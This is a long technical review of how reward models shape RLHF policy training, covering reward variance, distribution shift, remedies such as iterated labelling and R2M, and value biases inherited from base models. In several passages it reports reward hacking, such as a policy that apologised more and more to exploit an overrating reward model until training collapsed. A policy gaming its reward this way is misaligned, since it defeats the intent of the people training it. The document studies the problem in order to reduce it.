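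Theorems 2 and 3 show that such reward models exist, but not that they are common. Both theorems assume "tabular" policies, in which each possible answer to each prompt has its own adjustable number, so learning about one answer doesn't carry over to similar ones. In a real language model, raising the probability of one clear explanation tends to raise that of others like it, which may help a policy find good answers that it rarely writes. The theorems also assume exact gradients and very small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples. This probably makes rare answers even harder to learn, because a policy cannot learn from an answer it never samples. Theorem 1 also assumes exact gradients and very small steps, but it doesn't assume tabular policies.

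### The Pythia experiment

To test this, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a pretrained model, on 10,000 examples of good answers. They then trained five reward models from the resulting policy, using about 33,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. The reward models differed only in the share of their training answer pairs that came from the policy, which was 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% or 0%. The remaining pairs came from UltraFeedback and had been written by other models.

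ArmoRM supplied every preference label and scored the final policies, so the "true reward" in this experiment is itself a reward model. Perfect accuracy here means perfect agreement with ArmoRM, which may or may not agree with people. Razin and colleagues also built a perfectly accurate reward model with low variance by dividing ArmoRM's scores by 1,000 on half of the training prompts, which leaves every ranking intact.

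| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% on-policy pairs | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| ArmoRM, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| ArmoRM | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Before computing the variances, Razin and colleagues divided each reward model's scores by their standard deviation over 5,000 of the policy's answers, ten to each of 500 prompts. Each variance is therefore roughly a share of the total. For the reward model trained entirely on the policy's own answers, about 63% of the variance is between answers to the same prompt, and the other 37% is between prompts. Only the 63% can guide training, because adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt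 has no effect on training. For the reward model trained only on other models' answers, the share that can guide training is about half as large. That reward model is also the most accurate of the five on UltraFeedback answers, so someone choosing from an ordinary benchmark might well pick it.

They then trained the policy with RLOO, three times with each reward model. The shrunken version of ArmoRM raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. During the first couple of epochs, a learned reward model even worked better than training on ArmoRM directly, although they used ArmoRM to measure the true reward. After one epoch, which in their software covers half of the training prompts, reward variance correlated at 0.83 with the rise in true reward. The correlation was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's answers and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback answers.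 An average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

These correlations appear to come from six reward models, since the published rank correlations fit six data points. The rank correlation between variance and true reward is 0.71, but with six points, significance at the 5% level would require about 0.89. Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment four times with Pythia-1B, varying the fine-tuning data, the stand-in for true reward and the way they normalised scores. In these repeats, the correlation between variance and the rise in true reward was only 0.26 to 0.41. The combined measure did better, at 0.73 to 0.89 in three of them and 0.29 in the fourth, where the learned reward models hardly differed in variance. Variance predicted much better how fast the policy raised the score it was training on, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.98 across all five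 experiments. The theory is more closely concerned with that score than with the true reward, which is what matters to someone borrowing a reward model.

Across the five learned reward models in the table, variance and accuracy on the policy's own answers decrease together. It is therefore unclear whether a reward model trained on other models' answers does worse because its scores are too close together or because it makes more mistakes on this policy's answers. The evidence that variance matters separately comes mainly from the two versions of ArmoRM. One version is artificial, since few real reward models give nearly equal scores to all answers on exactly half of the prompts, but changing that fraction or how much the scores were shrunk made little difference to the results.

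### Four public reward models and six policies

The experiment closest to actual borrowing used four reward models that anyone can download. Their scores on the original RewardBench ranged from 65.4 for RM-Gemma-2B to 90.9 for GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. Razin and colleagues trained six starting policies with each of them, three times per pairing, and measured the rise in ArmoRM's score:

| Starting policy | RM-Gemma-2B | RM-Tulu-V2-8B | GRM-Gemma-2-2B | GRM-Llama-3.2-3B |
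|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, fine-tuned | 0.108 | 0.173 | 0.176 | 0.148 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned | 0.274 | 0.320 | 0.280 | 0.278 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.101 | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.124 |
| Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.131 | 0.140 | 0.167 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, fine-tuned | 0.243 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.272 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 0.094 | 0.091 | 0.096 | 0.099 |

The best reward model changes with the policy, at least among the smaller policies. RM-Tulu-V2-8B is clearly the best for the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B but has the lowest average for Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, which was trained from the same base model. GRM-Llama-3.2-3B comes first for all three larger policies, although its lead on the last row is well within the noise. The top two on Pythia-1B are also too close to rank.

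Variance explains only part of this pattern. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for all six policies, and the score it assigned rose the most in every case. It never produced the best result as measured by ArmoRM, because it was the least accurate. For Pythia-1B, the reward model with the highest average result had the lowest variance of the four. The ranking of the reward models by variance also hardly changes between policies, so it cannot explain most of the changes in which one works best. The table is good evidence that results depend on the pairing of reward model and policy, but weaker evidence that reward variance is the reason.

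In the larger experiment by Shang and colleagues, which compared 13 reward models, internlm2-1_8b-reward was the best for OLMo-2-1B-SFT, raising its ArmoRM score by 0.281. The same reward model lowered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct's score by an average of 1.945 over three runs, while the other 12 raised it by 0.35 to 0.46. The accuracy of internlm2-1_8b-reward on the training prompts was 83% in both cases. Slow learning cannot explain such a large drop. The policy must have moved a long way in a bad direction, which points to reward hacking or unstable training.

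Shang and colleagues also prove that reward variance at the start of training can be a misleading guide to how quickly a policy will improve. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all the others have −1, and that the policy is much more likely to produce the mediocre answer than the best one. Training first moves nearly all the probability onto the mediocre answer, so the reward variance collapses and progress can stall for an arbitrarily long time. If a reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, the policy learns the best answer sooner, even though the initial variance was lower. The proof uses exact gradients and a simple kind of policy in which answers do not resemble one another. When the mediocre and best answers are similar enough, learning one can help with the other.

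### Why best-of-N needs only the right order

None of this applies to best-of-N sampling, where the gaps between scores make no difference. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal here, whatever the policy, because it picks a candidate with the highest true reward from any set.

If Policy B from the earlier example writes the great answer in any of its N samples, best-of-N will select it, however small its lead in reward. In training, a small lead produces a small update, and the policy needs many such updates before it writes the great answer often. A reward model that ranks answers well but scores them close together would thus do well in best-of-16 and badly in PPO, which is the pattern Malik and colleagues found with their Llama-based reward models. Measuring the variance of those models' scores on the Tülu policy's answers would show whether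 this is what happened.

### Rescaling the scores or training for longer

One way to widen small gaps is to multiply every score by a constant *c*, which multiplies the variance by *c*². Razin and colleagues tried this in preliminary experiments and saw the same trends as before. Their explanation is that training estimates the gradient from a few samples, so noise can dominate the estimate when variance is low, and rescaling amplifies the noise along with the signal. Multiplying the scores by *c* is also the same as dividing β by *c* and multiplying the whole objective by *c*. They trained with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its steps to the recent size of the gradients, so most of the change in the objective's scale would cancel out and the main effect would be a weaker KL penalty.

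In one of the Pythia-1B repeats, Razin and colleagues normalised differently, dividing each reward model's scores by the typical spread between answers to the same prompt, so that all the reward models had the same average variance. The original variances still predicted how fast the policy raised its training score, with a correlation of 0.94. They take this as a sign that their result does not depend on the method of normalisation. But with equal average variances, Theorem 1 sets the same limit for every reward model, other terms being equal, so average variance can't explain the remaining differences. These presumably come from something else that tends to accompany low variance, such as a spread concentrated on a few prompts.

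GRPO also rescales each prompt separately, dividing by the standard deviation of the scores in its group of answers. *Thompson Sampling via Fine-Tuning of LLMs* (2025) describes this kind of step as a learning rate that adapts to the variance. Rescaling strengthens the signal on prompts where scores are close together, but it also magnifies meaningless differences, and it can do nothing when all the scores are identical. When Razin and colleagues repeated the test of public reward models with GRPO on the three smaller policies, GRM-Gemma-2-2B performed best for Pythia-1B. For the fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost the clear lead it had under RLOO, and the differences among all four reward models were within the noise.

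Training for longer is a more promising remedy in theory, because Theorem 1 limits how fast the policy improves, not its final result. If policy B starts with a 1% chance of writing the great answer and β is 0.05, the best policy still writes it almost every time. Low variance only delays this result, but the longer run uses more compute and gives the policy more opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes. In the Pythia experiments, the true reward levelled off earlier with learned reward models than with ArmoRM, and sometimes began to fall. Policies trained with accurate reward models also tended to reach a given true reward while moving less from the starting policy. Accuracy therefore matters more in longer runs, while variance matters most in the short runs that developers usually prefer.

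### Small errors and near-ties

*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses a problem that would remain even with unlimited training. A slight change in the reward can abruptly change the best policy, even though the value of the best policy changes by at most a fixed multiple of the largest change in reward. If a reward model scores one answer 0.51 and another 0.50, the policy that maximises reward always gives the first. Lowering the first score by 0.02 makes the best policy always give the second, although the highest available score falls by only 0.01.

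A reward model with low variance gives nearly equal rewards to many of the answers that a policy is likely to write. Two reward models trained from the same recipe might differ only slightly on those answers and still produce policies that behave differently. Xu supports the theory mainly by reinterpreting other researchers' findings, and partly through experiments that perturb training with several rewards. The theory also describes fully optimised policies, whereas preference training normally stops well before full optimisation.

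Xu proves that a bonus for randomness removes the jumps, but the resulting policy chooses the best answer less consistently. The KL penalty has a similar effect. With β at 0.05 and two answers that start out equally likely, the change of 0.02 moves the first answer's probability from 55% to 45%. With β at 0.001, the same change moves it from almost 100% to almost zero. Lowering β to make up for a borrowed reward model's small gaps between scores therefore makes the final policy more sensitive to the model's small errors.

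## Why do reward models misjudge answers from policies they were not trained on?

A reward model learns what people prefer from the answers in its preference data. When it scores answers of a different kind, it has to extrapolate, and nothing in its training shows whether it does so correctly. Statisticians call this distribution shift. It makes the reward model's ranking of answers unreliable, whereas low reward variance can slow a policy's learning even when the ranking is correct. The controlled experiments that train policies with a reward model use policies of 8 billion parameters or fewer. For models of up to 70 billion parameters, the evidence is Meta's account of its own pipeline and a test of how often reward models agree with people.

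### Two sources of unfamiliar answers

A reused reward model can be scoring unfamiliar answers from the first step of training, because the new policy writes differently from the models that wrote the answers in the preference data. For example, in Razin and colleagues' Pythia experiment, the reward model trained only on other models' answers was much more accurate at ranking such answers than at ranking the policy's own.

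Meta reported a similar pattern in *Llama 2* (2023). Two public reward models that had scored 67 to 68% on Anthropic's helpfulness data matched the choices of Meta's annotators in only 53% and 54% of helpfulness comparisons, barely better than guessing. Meta's own helpfulness model matched them in 63%. Some of the drop has other causes. Meta's model also scored higher on the public datasets, at 71 to 80%, so Meta's comparisons were hard for every model. Meta's annotators also followed guidelines that the public models had never been trained on.

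The second source of unfamiliar answers affects every pipeline, borrowed parts or not. A reward model may start out perfectly suited to a policy, but training then changes the policy. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, show why more data of the original kind does not solve this. Let θ stand for the reward model's weights, π₁ for the starting policy and πᵢ for the policy at a later stage, and let L with a policy's name attached be the Bradley-Terry loss averaged over pairs which that policy wrote. Unlimited data from π₁ leads to the weights θ° that minimise the loss on π₁'s answers. The later policy needs the weights θ* that minimise the loss on its own answers. By definition,

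$$\mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^\circ) \;\ge\; \mathcal{L}_{\pi_i}(\theta^*)$$

and the gap can remain however many of π₁'s answers people judge. The argument assumes that the reward model cannot represent human preferences exactly. If it could, the same weights would be best for both policies. Fitting a straight line to a curve has the same difficulty, since the best line for one stretch of the curve is usually a poor fit for the next. Real datasets are also finite, so a reward model may have seen no examples at all of what the later policy writes.

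### How training magnifies the errors

Even random errors in a reward model don't cancel out, because training selects for high scores. Suppose a policy writes ten equally good answers, and the reward model's errors on them are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of one point. The highest-scoring answer will score about 1.5 points above the average, entirely because of error. With a thousand answers, the gap grows to about 3.2 points.

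Best-of-N sampling stops there, but policy training makes overrated answers more common and then samples again from the changed policy. With β at 0.05, half a point of undeserved score multiplies an answer's odds in the optimal policy by about 22,000. Underrated answers become rarer, so the policy produces less evidence that the reward model was wrong about them. Distribution shift also makes the reward model's errors larger as the policy moves away from the training data.

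*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the resulting reward hacking. The reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies, and the policy apologised more and more until training collapsed. Reward hacking is usually less dramatic. According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), the learned reward almost always keeps rising, while real quality rises for a while and then often falls.

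Drift does not always have this effect. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the reward is a judge model's estimate of the probability that an answer is correct. Over 100 steps of training Qwen3-1.7B, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy, measured on 25,600 answers, although nobody had calibrated the judge on that policy's answers. But the questions all had an answer key, which leaves less room for style to raise the reward than open-ended chat does, and 100 steps is a short run.

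### Ten policies and ten reward models

Lu, Shen and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to measure the mismatch directly in *It Takes Two*. They made ten policies from Llama 2 7B by varying the amount of fine-tuning data from none to 10,000 examples. They also made ten reward models of increasing accuracy, using up to 100,000 pairs of answers from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. Then they trained every policy with every reward model using PPO and had GPT-4 grade the results. Better policies and better reward models generally gave better results up to a point, after which improving either made no difference.

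To find out why, Lu and colleagues first checked the policies and reward models separately. The best policies wrote good answers to the training prompts, and the reward models could tell good reference answers to those prompts from worse ones. That left the possibility that the reward models had trouble with the policies' own answers. To test this, they had the best and fifth-best policies each answer 1,000 prompts, and asked computer science experts which answer was better. The best reward model disagreed with the experts on 35% of pairs according to the abstract and about 40% according to the body of the paper. An appendix gives an agreement rate of 60.5%, which fits the second figure. The agreement rate was almost the same when they repeated the test with Llama 2 models of 13 and 70 billion parameters, at 60.7% and 60.4%.

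Much of this disagreement may have little to do with distribution shift. The same appendix lists a score of 66.1 for the 7-billion-parameter models, which appears to be the reward model's percent accuracy on ordinary test pairs, though the column headings seem to be swapped. If so, moving to the policies' answers lowered the reward model's accuracy by only about six points. Close pairs are hard for any reward model. Meta's helpfulness model agreed with annotators on 81% of pairs where they saw a significant difference and on 55% where they saw almost none. Lu and colleagues do not report how often their own annotators agreed with one another, which would show how much agreement was possible.

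The policies and reward models all came from Llama 2 7B, and the reward models started from fine-tuned policies, so sharing a base model does not remove the problem. The reward models' preference data, however, consisted of answers people posted online. By contrast, Malik and colleagues' Llama-based reward models did not start from the same checkpoint as the policy, but their training data included some of the policy's own answers, and they picked out its best answers well in best-of-16. Unfamiliar answers at the start of training therefore can't explain their poor PPO results. The policy's drift during training might, but the matched reward models had to deal with drift too, so it would explain the gap only if the matched models extrapolated better.

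Lu and colleagues turned their finding into a score for each prompt, called SEAM, short for "seamlessness". It estimates how likely a policy is to write bad answers that the reward model overrates:

$$\mathrm{SEAM}(x) = \sum_{y \in B} \pi(y \mid x)\,\max\{\,r(x,y) - r(x,y_g),\,0\,\}$$

Here *B* is a set of bad answers to prompt *x*, and *y_g* is a good reference answer. A bad answer counts only if the reward model scores it above the good one. The three versions of SEAM differ in how they obtain the bad answers. One uses 30 worse answers written by GPT-4, another uses the answers to 30 similar questions, and the third alters text until the reward model makes a mistake. GPT-4's answers worked best. The altered text reliably caused the reward model to make mistakes, but the policy would almost never have written it.

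Dropping the worst 20% of prompts before training improved results by 4.5%, while dropping a random 20% made no significant difference. With GPT-4's bad answers, better policies and reward models also kept improving results for longer. Across three pairings of policy and reward model, the worst prompts overlapped by 64 to 72%. A list of the worst prompts might therefore be partly reusable, at least among models with the same base and data.

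To avoid penalising long answers, Lu and colleagues replaced the probability π(y | x) with the average log-probability per token. This is negative, so a low score now marks a bad prompt. Taken literally, the change reverses the intended weighting by giving less likely mistakes more weight. If the reward model overrates two bad answers by one point each, an unlikely one with an average log-probability of −3 contributes −3, while a likelier one at −1 contributes −1. The filter would then drop the prompt with the less likely mistake first. Its success suggests that it depended mostly on the size of the reward model's errors.

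### Collecting new labels in rounds

The most direct remedy is to have people judge the new answers and then retrain the reward model on those judgments. Anthropic called this iterated online RLHF in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022). Its crowdworkers clearly preferred models trained this way to ones trained on a fixed dataset, but their ratings still did not match the reward models' predictions.

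Meta kept retraining the reward models for Llama 2 because, it said, a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly if it never sees the kind of answers a new chat model gives. Annotators compared answers in weekly batches, and before each new round of tuning Meta collected comparisons of answers from its latest chat models. It retrained the reward models as data came in and used them to train the next version, from RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5. By the end, Meta had more than 1.4 million comparisons of its own. It also kept training on the public preference datasets it had used while waiting for its first labels, because it saw no harm from them.

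Training the third version only on the best samples from the second made it worse at writing rhyming poems, which Meta fixed by adding the best samples from all earlier versions. Meta's results do not isolate the effect of fresh labels, because the amount of data, the prompts and the training algorithm also changed between versions.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) simulated the process under more controlled conditions, with a 410-million-parameter policy and reward models of 70 and 160 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model stood in for the human annotators. In each of four rounds, it labelled the latest policy's answers to 1,000 prompts, and the researchers then trained a new reward model and a new policy.

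In the first round, the policy's true score collapsed to below zero by the time its KL divergence from its starting point reached about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive at that distance with every method tested for combining the data. Even using only the newest labels worked much better than the first round. Both used the same amount of data, so the improvement must come from whose answers were labelled. Pooling the labels from all rounds worked best, but it also used four times as much data by the end.

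Improvement slowed after three rounds, and some reward hacking remained after four. Restarting each round from the fine-tuned model was safest, because a policy that had already learned to exploit one reward model often failed to recover under the next. Wolf and colleagues used a very weak KL penalty (β = 0.0001), so a run with a more typical penalty would probably start exploiting the reward model later and gain less from new labels.

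### Reweighting the labels a team already has

Ackermann and colleagues try to get some of the same benefit without new labels. Some pairs in the original dataset resemble what the policy writes now, and others resemble only what it used to write. Giving the first kind more weight makes the old dataset stand in for a new one. The technique is called importance weighting, and the weight of a pair is

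$$w(x, y_c, y_r) = \frac{\pi_i(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_i(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_1(y_c \mid x)\;\pi_1(y_r \mid x)}$$

where π₁ wrote the pair and πᵢ is the current policy. If the current policy is twice as likely to write each of the two answers, the pair counts four times as much in the reward model's loss. The verdict does not appear in the formula because a person's preference between two given answers does not depend on which model wrote them.

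The method begins with an ordinary reward model, trained on pairs from the starting policy, and runs PPO for 100,000 samples. It then computes the weights, retrains the reward model on the same pairs and labels, and resumes PPO with it. From then on, the KL penalty measures distance from the current policy instead of the original one, since the new reward model should be accurate near the current policy. The main experiments repeat this until the policy has trained with two or three reward models in turn.

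The weights become unreliable when the two policies differ greatly, when answers are long or when the dataset is small. If the current policy makes each token 10% more likely, a pair of 106-token answers gets a weight of about 600 million, and a few such pairs can outweigh all the others. The error bound that Ackermann and colleagues prove grows in proportion to the largest possible weight. If that weight is ten times larger, the same guarantee typically requires about a hundred times as many pairs. Weighting also cannot correct the reward model's errors on new kinds of answers that the dataset does not contain.

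To control this, they raised every weight to the power of 0.001. The weight of 600 million becomes about 1.02, which leaves little of the correction, but the results still improved. For summaries of Reddit posts, they measured how often a larger reward model, which also supplied the training labels, preferred the policy's summaries to reference summaries. This win rate rose from 62.9% with PPO to 73.6% for a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model, and from 80.5% to 89.6% for Qwen 2.5 1.5B. For a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model trained with GRPO, it rose from 64.9% to 79.8%. On a chat task, the two smaller models gained only about three points each. When GPT-4.1 nano supplied the labels and judged the summaries, the win rate rose from 57.0% to 70.4%.

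A test with parts of the method removed suggests that reweighting was not the main cause of the gain. Plain PPO reached 59.6% and the full method reached 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the reference for the KL penalty gave 67.5%, which accounts for about two thirds of the gain. The other four points could come from the weights or just from retraining the reward model, because Ackermann and colleagues did not test retraining with equal weights. They also ran each variant only once. The theory clearly explains why old labels go out of date, but the experiments are weaker evidence that importance weighting fixes the problem.

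Krishna and Sahoo (2024), in *Solving the Inverse Alignment Problem for Efficient RLHF*, tried a simpler way to favour relevant labels. From about 75,000 stored pairs, they picked 2,000 whose style resembled the policy's current answers, fine-tuned the reward model on them, and repeated the selection after a round of PPO. After two rounds, the policies from their four selection methods won 53 to 59% of comparisons with a policy whose reward model had used 2,000 random pairs. Against a policy whose reward model had used all the stored pairs, the policies from two of the methods won 55% of the time and those from the other two won 41%. The policy was GPT-2 medium, a 2019 model with 345 million parameters.

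### Updating the reward model at every step

Huang and colleagues' method, R2M, changes the reward model throughout training and needs no stored preference data. It gives the reward model access to the policy's hidden states, the numbers a network computes for each token before predicting the next one. The hidden states for the same answer change as the policy changes, so they carry some information about how much the policy has changed.

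At each step of the chat experiments, the policy generates eight answers to each of 64 prompts, and the system records the policy's hidden states. The reward model processes each answer and produces its usual internal summary. A small added cross-attention module uses that summary to select relevant information from the hidden states. The score is computed from a mixture of the summary and this new information, with the new information's share rising from zero to 30 or 40%. After the policy updates, the system pairs the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt, labels the higher-scoring one as preferred, and trains the cross-attention module and the scoring layer on these pairs. The rest of the reward model stays frozen, which limits the compute needed.

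A second term in Huang and colleagues' loss is meant to widen the gaps between scores. Because they standardise the scores within each group before computing this term, it can only make one answer stand out more from the others, not increase the scores' overall spread.

They used a public reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, with two policies, so the experiment involves real borrowing. The results for Llama 3 8B Instruct with RLOO show what each part contributed. The figures are win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark, after a correction for answer length:

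| Reward model during training | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No preference training | 22.9 |
| Public reward model, frozen | 28.4 |
| Trained further on UltraFeedback, then frozen | 30.5 |
| Only the scoring layer updated during training | 31.0 |
| R2M with random noise in place of hidden states | 25.4 |
| R2M | 34.5 |

Updating the scoring layer alone gave a little under half of the gain over the frozen reward model. The policy's hidden states seem to account for much of the rest, since replacing them with noise gave a worse result than the frozen reward model. R2M raised the win rate from 21.9% to 24.8% for Qwen 2.5 3B Instruct, which comes from a different model family than the reward model. Huang and colleagues report that the reward model's accuracy on UltraFeedback test pairs rose from 72% to 77% with the Qwen policy and to 79% with the Llama policy.

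This method's success is surprising because the reward model labels its own training pairs. If it scores apologies too highly, the most apologetic answer may become the preferred one in the next pair and reinforce the mistake. The gain in accuracy shows that this did not happen in general, but the test used stored answers, not ones the policy wrote late in training. The Llama policy's answers were also slightly shorter than with the frozen reward model, which is some evidence against padding, a common form of reward hacking.

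*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) also uses no new human labels. It updates the policy and the reward model in turn, training the reward model on pairs of the policy's answers from before and after an update. Training on those pairs alone made the reward model slightly worse, apparently because it lost some of its earlier training, so the method mixes in pairs labelled by the original reward model.

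### What each remedy costs a borrower

All these methods need more than a frozen reward model that returns scores. For a team reusing someone else's reward model, lacking the other things they need can be a bigger problem than the computing time.

| Remedy | What the borrower needs | Extra work | Largest policy tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping prompts with SEAM | A good answer to each prompt, and bad ones to compare | Scoring about 30 bad answers per prompt | 7 billion |
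| New labels in rounds | People or a trusted model to judge answers | Labelling and retraining in every round | 70 billion, without a controlled comparison |
| Off-policy correction | The original preference data and the model that wrote it | 19% more running time with three reward models | 6.9 billion |
| Selecting similar pairs | The original preference data | About 15 minutes on one GPU per reward model | 345 million |
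| R2M | The weights of the reward model and the policy | A small update at every step | 8 billion |

Off-policy correction adds little time for a team that built its own pipeline. In Ackermann and colleagues' timing test, it lengthened a run from 549 to 653 minutes. A team reusing someone else's reward model or data may be unable to apply it, because the formula needs the probability that the original model gave to every answer. Someone who has downloaded only a reward model has neither the answers nor that original model. Public datasets often mix answers from several models, some of them closed, with answers written by people, which have no such probability.

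Weighted Preference Optimization, an earlier variant of DPO, avoids this by weighting pairs only by the current policy's probabilities. Ackermann and colleagues point out that this adjustment is correct only if the original model was equally likely to write every answer. In their tests, Weighted Preference Optimization beat ordinary DPO in three of six settings and did worse in the other three.

R2M suits someone who has only a reward model checkpoint, provided they can change the weights of both the reward model and the policy. The adapted reward model is harder for others to reuse, because it needs a policy's hidden states to score an answer and has been trained on those of only one policy.

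New human labels cost the most, but no other remedy here adds evidence about what people think of the new policy's answers. Reweighting can't reveal that people dislike a habit absent from the old data, and a reward model that labels its own training pairs may not detect this either. A team could have an AI model judge the answers for much less, but would then depend on how well that model judges unfamiliar answers. After a few rounds of labelling, the team will have trained its own reward model on its own policy's answers, and the borrowed reward model will have saved it little more than the first round.

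## What does a reward model inherit from the model it was built on?

A team that trains its own reward model still has to start from a language model, and its choice of base model affects the result. Reward models trained on the same preference data but built on different base models differ in accuracy and in which words and answers they score highly. The controlled evidence comes mostly from models with 2 to 10 billion parameters, and it does not show that these inherited differences cause the failures in policy training.

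### Scoring every possible one-word answer

A reward model can score any text, so researchers can give it every token in its vocabulary as a complete answer to a prompt and rank the tokens by score. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) introduced this method, called exhaustive token search. The researchers applied it to ten public reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 models and four on Google's Gemma 2, using the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each Llama-based model scored about 128,000 tokens and each Gemma-based model about 256,000, including word fragments, emoji and bits of code.

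Two of the ten reward models came from the same developer, who had trained them on the same preference data. The one built on Gemma 2 2B scored variants of "love" highest, while the one built on Llama 3.2 3B scored "freedom" highest. The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Christian and colleagues suggested in 2025 that this reflected different training aims, harmlessness for the first model and helpfulness for the second. Since the preference data was identical, the base model seems a likelier source of the difference.

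The statistical evidence in that first study was weaker than the example. Sharing a base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similarly two reward models ranked tokens. Once the analysis also included developer, size and RewardBench rank, RewardBench rank accounted for nearly all of it, and the effect of the base model fell short of the usual threshold for significance. These factors are hard to separate with only ten models. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and ranked in the top five, while all the Llama-based models had 3 or 8 billion and ranked between 10th and 20th.

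### Agency and communion

Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested the same ten reward models again with a dictionary that psychologists use to study values. It lists words of agency, which concern individual goals (freedom, success, ability), and words of communion, which concern relationships (love, family, friendship). To save computation, they scored only the dictionary's nouns, not the whole vocabulary.

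Half of the 54 prompts asked for the best thing and half for the worst, with variations in the adjective, phrases such as "ever" or "in the world", and the request for a single word. These variations test whether the result holds when the prompt is reworded, but the prompts cover only two questions.

When asked for the best thing, Llama-based reward models ranked words of agency higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked words of communion higher. The group averages differed by 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). If the rankings were normally distributed, a random ranking from the higher group would be higher than a random one from the lower group about 61% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no difference.

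In both families, communion words still outnumbered agency words, on average, among a model's ten highest-scoring tokens. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 and 2.3.

When the prompts asked for the worst thing, the pattern reversed, and Llama-based models ranked words of communion higher than Gemma-based ones did. The reversal matters because a reward model might simply give higher scores to words to which its base model assigns high probability, in which case the same words should rank higher whatever the question. Something like this may have happened with a second dictionary, which covers five moral concerns. For both questions, Llama-based models ranked words of authority higher, while Gemma-based models ranked words of loyalty and sanctity higher. Only care clearly reversed. The evidence for inherited values is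 therefore much stronger for agency and communion than for authority, loyalty or sanctity.

### The same difference in the language models

If reward models inherit these preferences, the language models they were built on should have them too. Christian and colleagues checked how likely Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B were to answer the prompts with each of 82 nouns. The same pattern appeared in the chat versions and in the pretrained versions, which had had no preference training.

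They also compared the two families across the whole vocabulary. Rearranging the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty gives the reward that would turn one model, π₁, into another, π₂:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi_2(y \mid x)}{\pi_1(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

where *c(x)* is the same for every answer to a prompt. This works badly for rare tokens. If one model gives a token a probability of one in a billion and the other one in a quadrillion, the logarithm of the ratio is 13.8, although neither model would ever write the token. Christian and colleagues therefore multiplied the log ratio by the average of the two probabilities. To check the measure, they trained a copy of Gemma 2 2B to answer with ten words of authority, and the measure recovered all ten.

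On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" was the token that most distinguished Llama 3.2 3B from Gemma 2 2B, while a formatting token, followed by "Love", most distinguished Gemma from Llama. "Freedom" scored above "Love" on this scale in all 21 pairings of a Llama 3 model (1 to 70 billion parameters) with a Gemma 2 model (2 to 27 billion), and the gap generally grew with model size. This is the only evidence of the difference above 27 billion parameters, and it covers a single question and language models, not reward models.

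### Training on identical data

Public reward models differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of the base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own. They started from the chat versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B and used the same data and settings for both. They trained one pair of reward models on about 77,000 preferences from the Skywork dataset and others on 13,000 to 106,000 preferences from Unified Feedback. Every 1,000 steps, they saved a checkpoint and used it to score every token in the vocabulary as an answer to the question about the greatest thing.

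With the Skywork data, the gap between the two reward models narrowed over the first four checkpoints, then stayed roughly constant for the remaining 60% of training. By the fourth checkpoint, each model had processed about 64,000 pairs, a little less than one pass through the data. The Gemma-based model had begun to score words such as "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model had begun to score "families" higher and "accuracy" lower.

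The gap between Llama-based and Gemma-based reward models depended on the amount of training data, but little on its source. Smaller datasets left a clear gap, and it took about 100,000 pairs to mitigate it. Reward models built on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct favoured communion even more strongly than the Gemma-based ones. Their gap with the Llama-based models did not narrow during training on Skywork data, and it remained even with 106,000 pairs from Unified Feedback.

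A large gap also remained between the "love" and "freedom" models from the 2025 study, whose developer had trained them on more than 630,000 pairs. The developer's method keeps the part of the network that predicts the next token and penalises changes that would damage it. Christian and colleagues point out that this may preserve more of the base model's preferences than ordinary training does, so the result does not show that 630,000 pairs are too few to close the gap in general.

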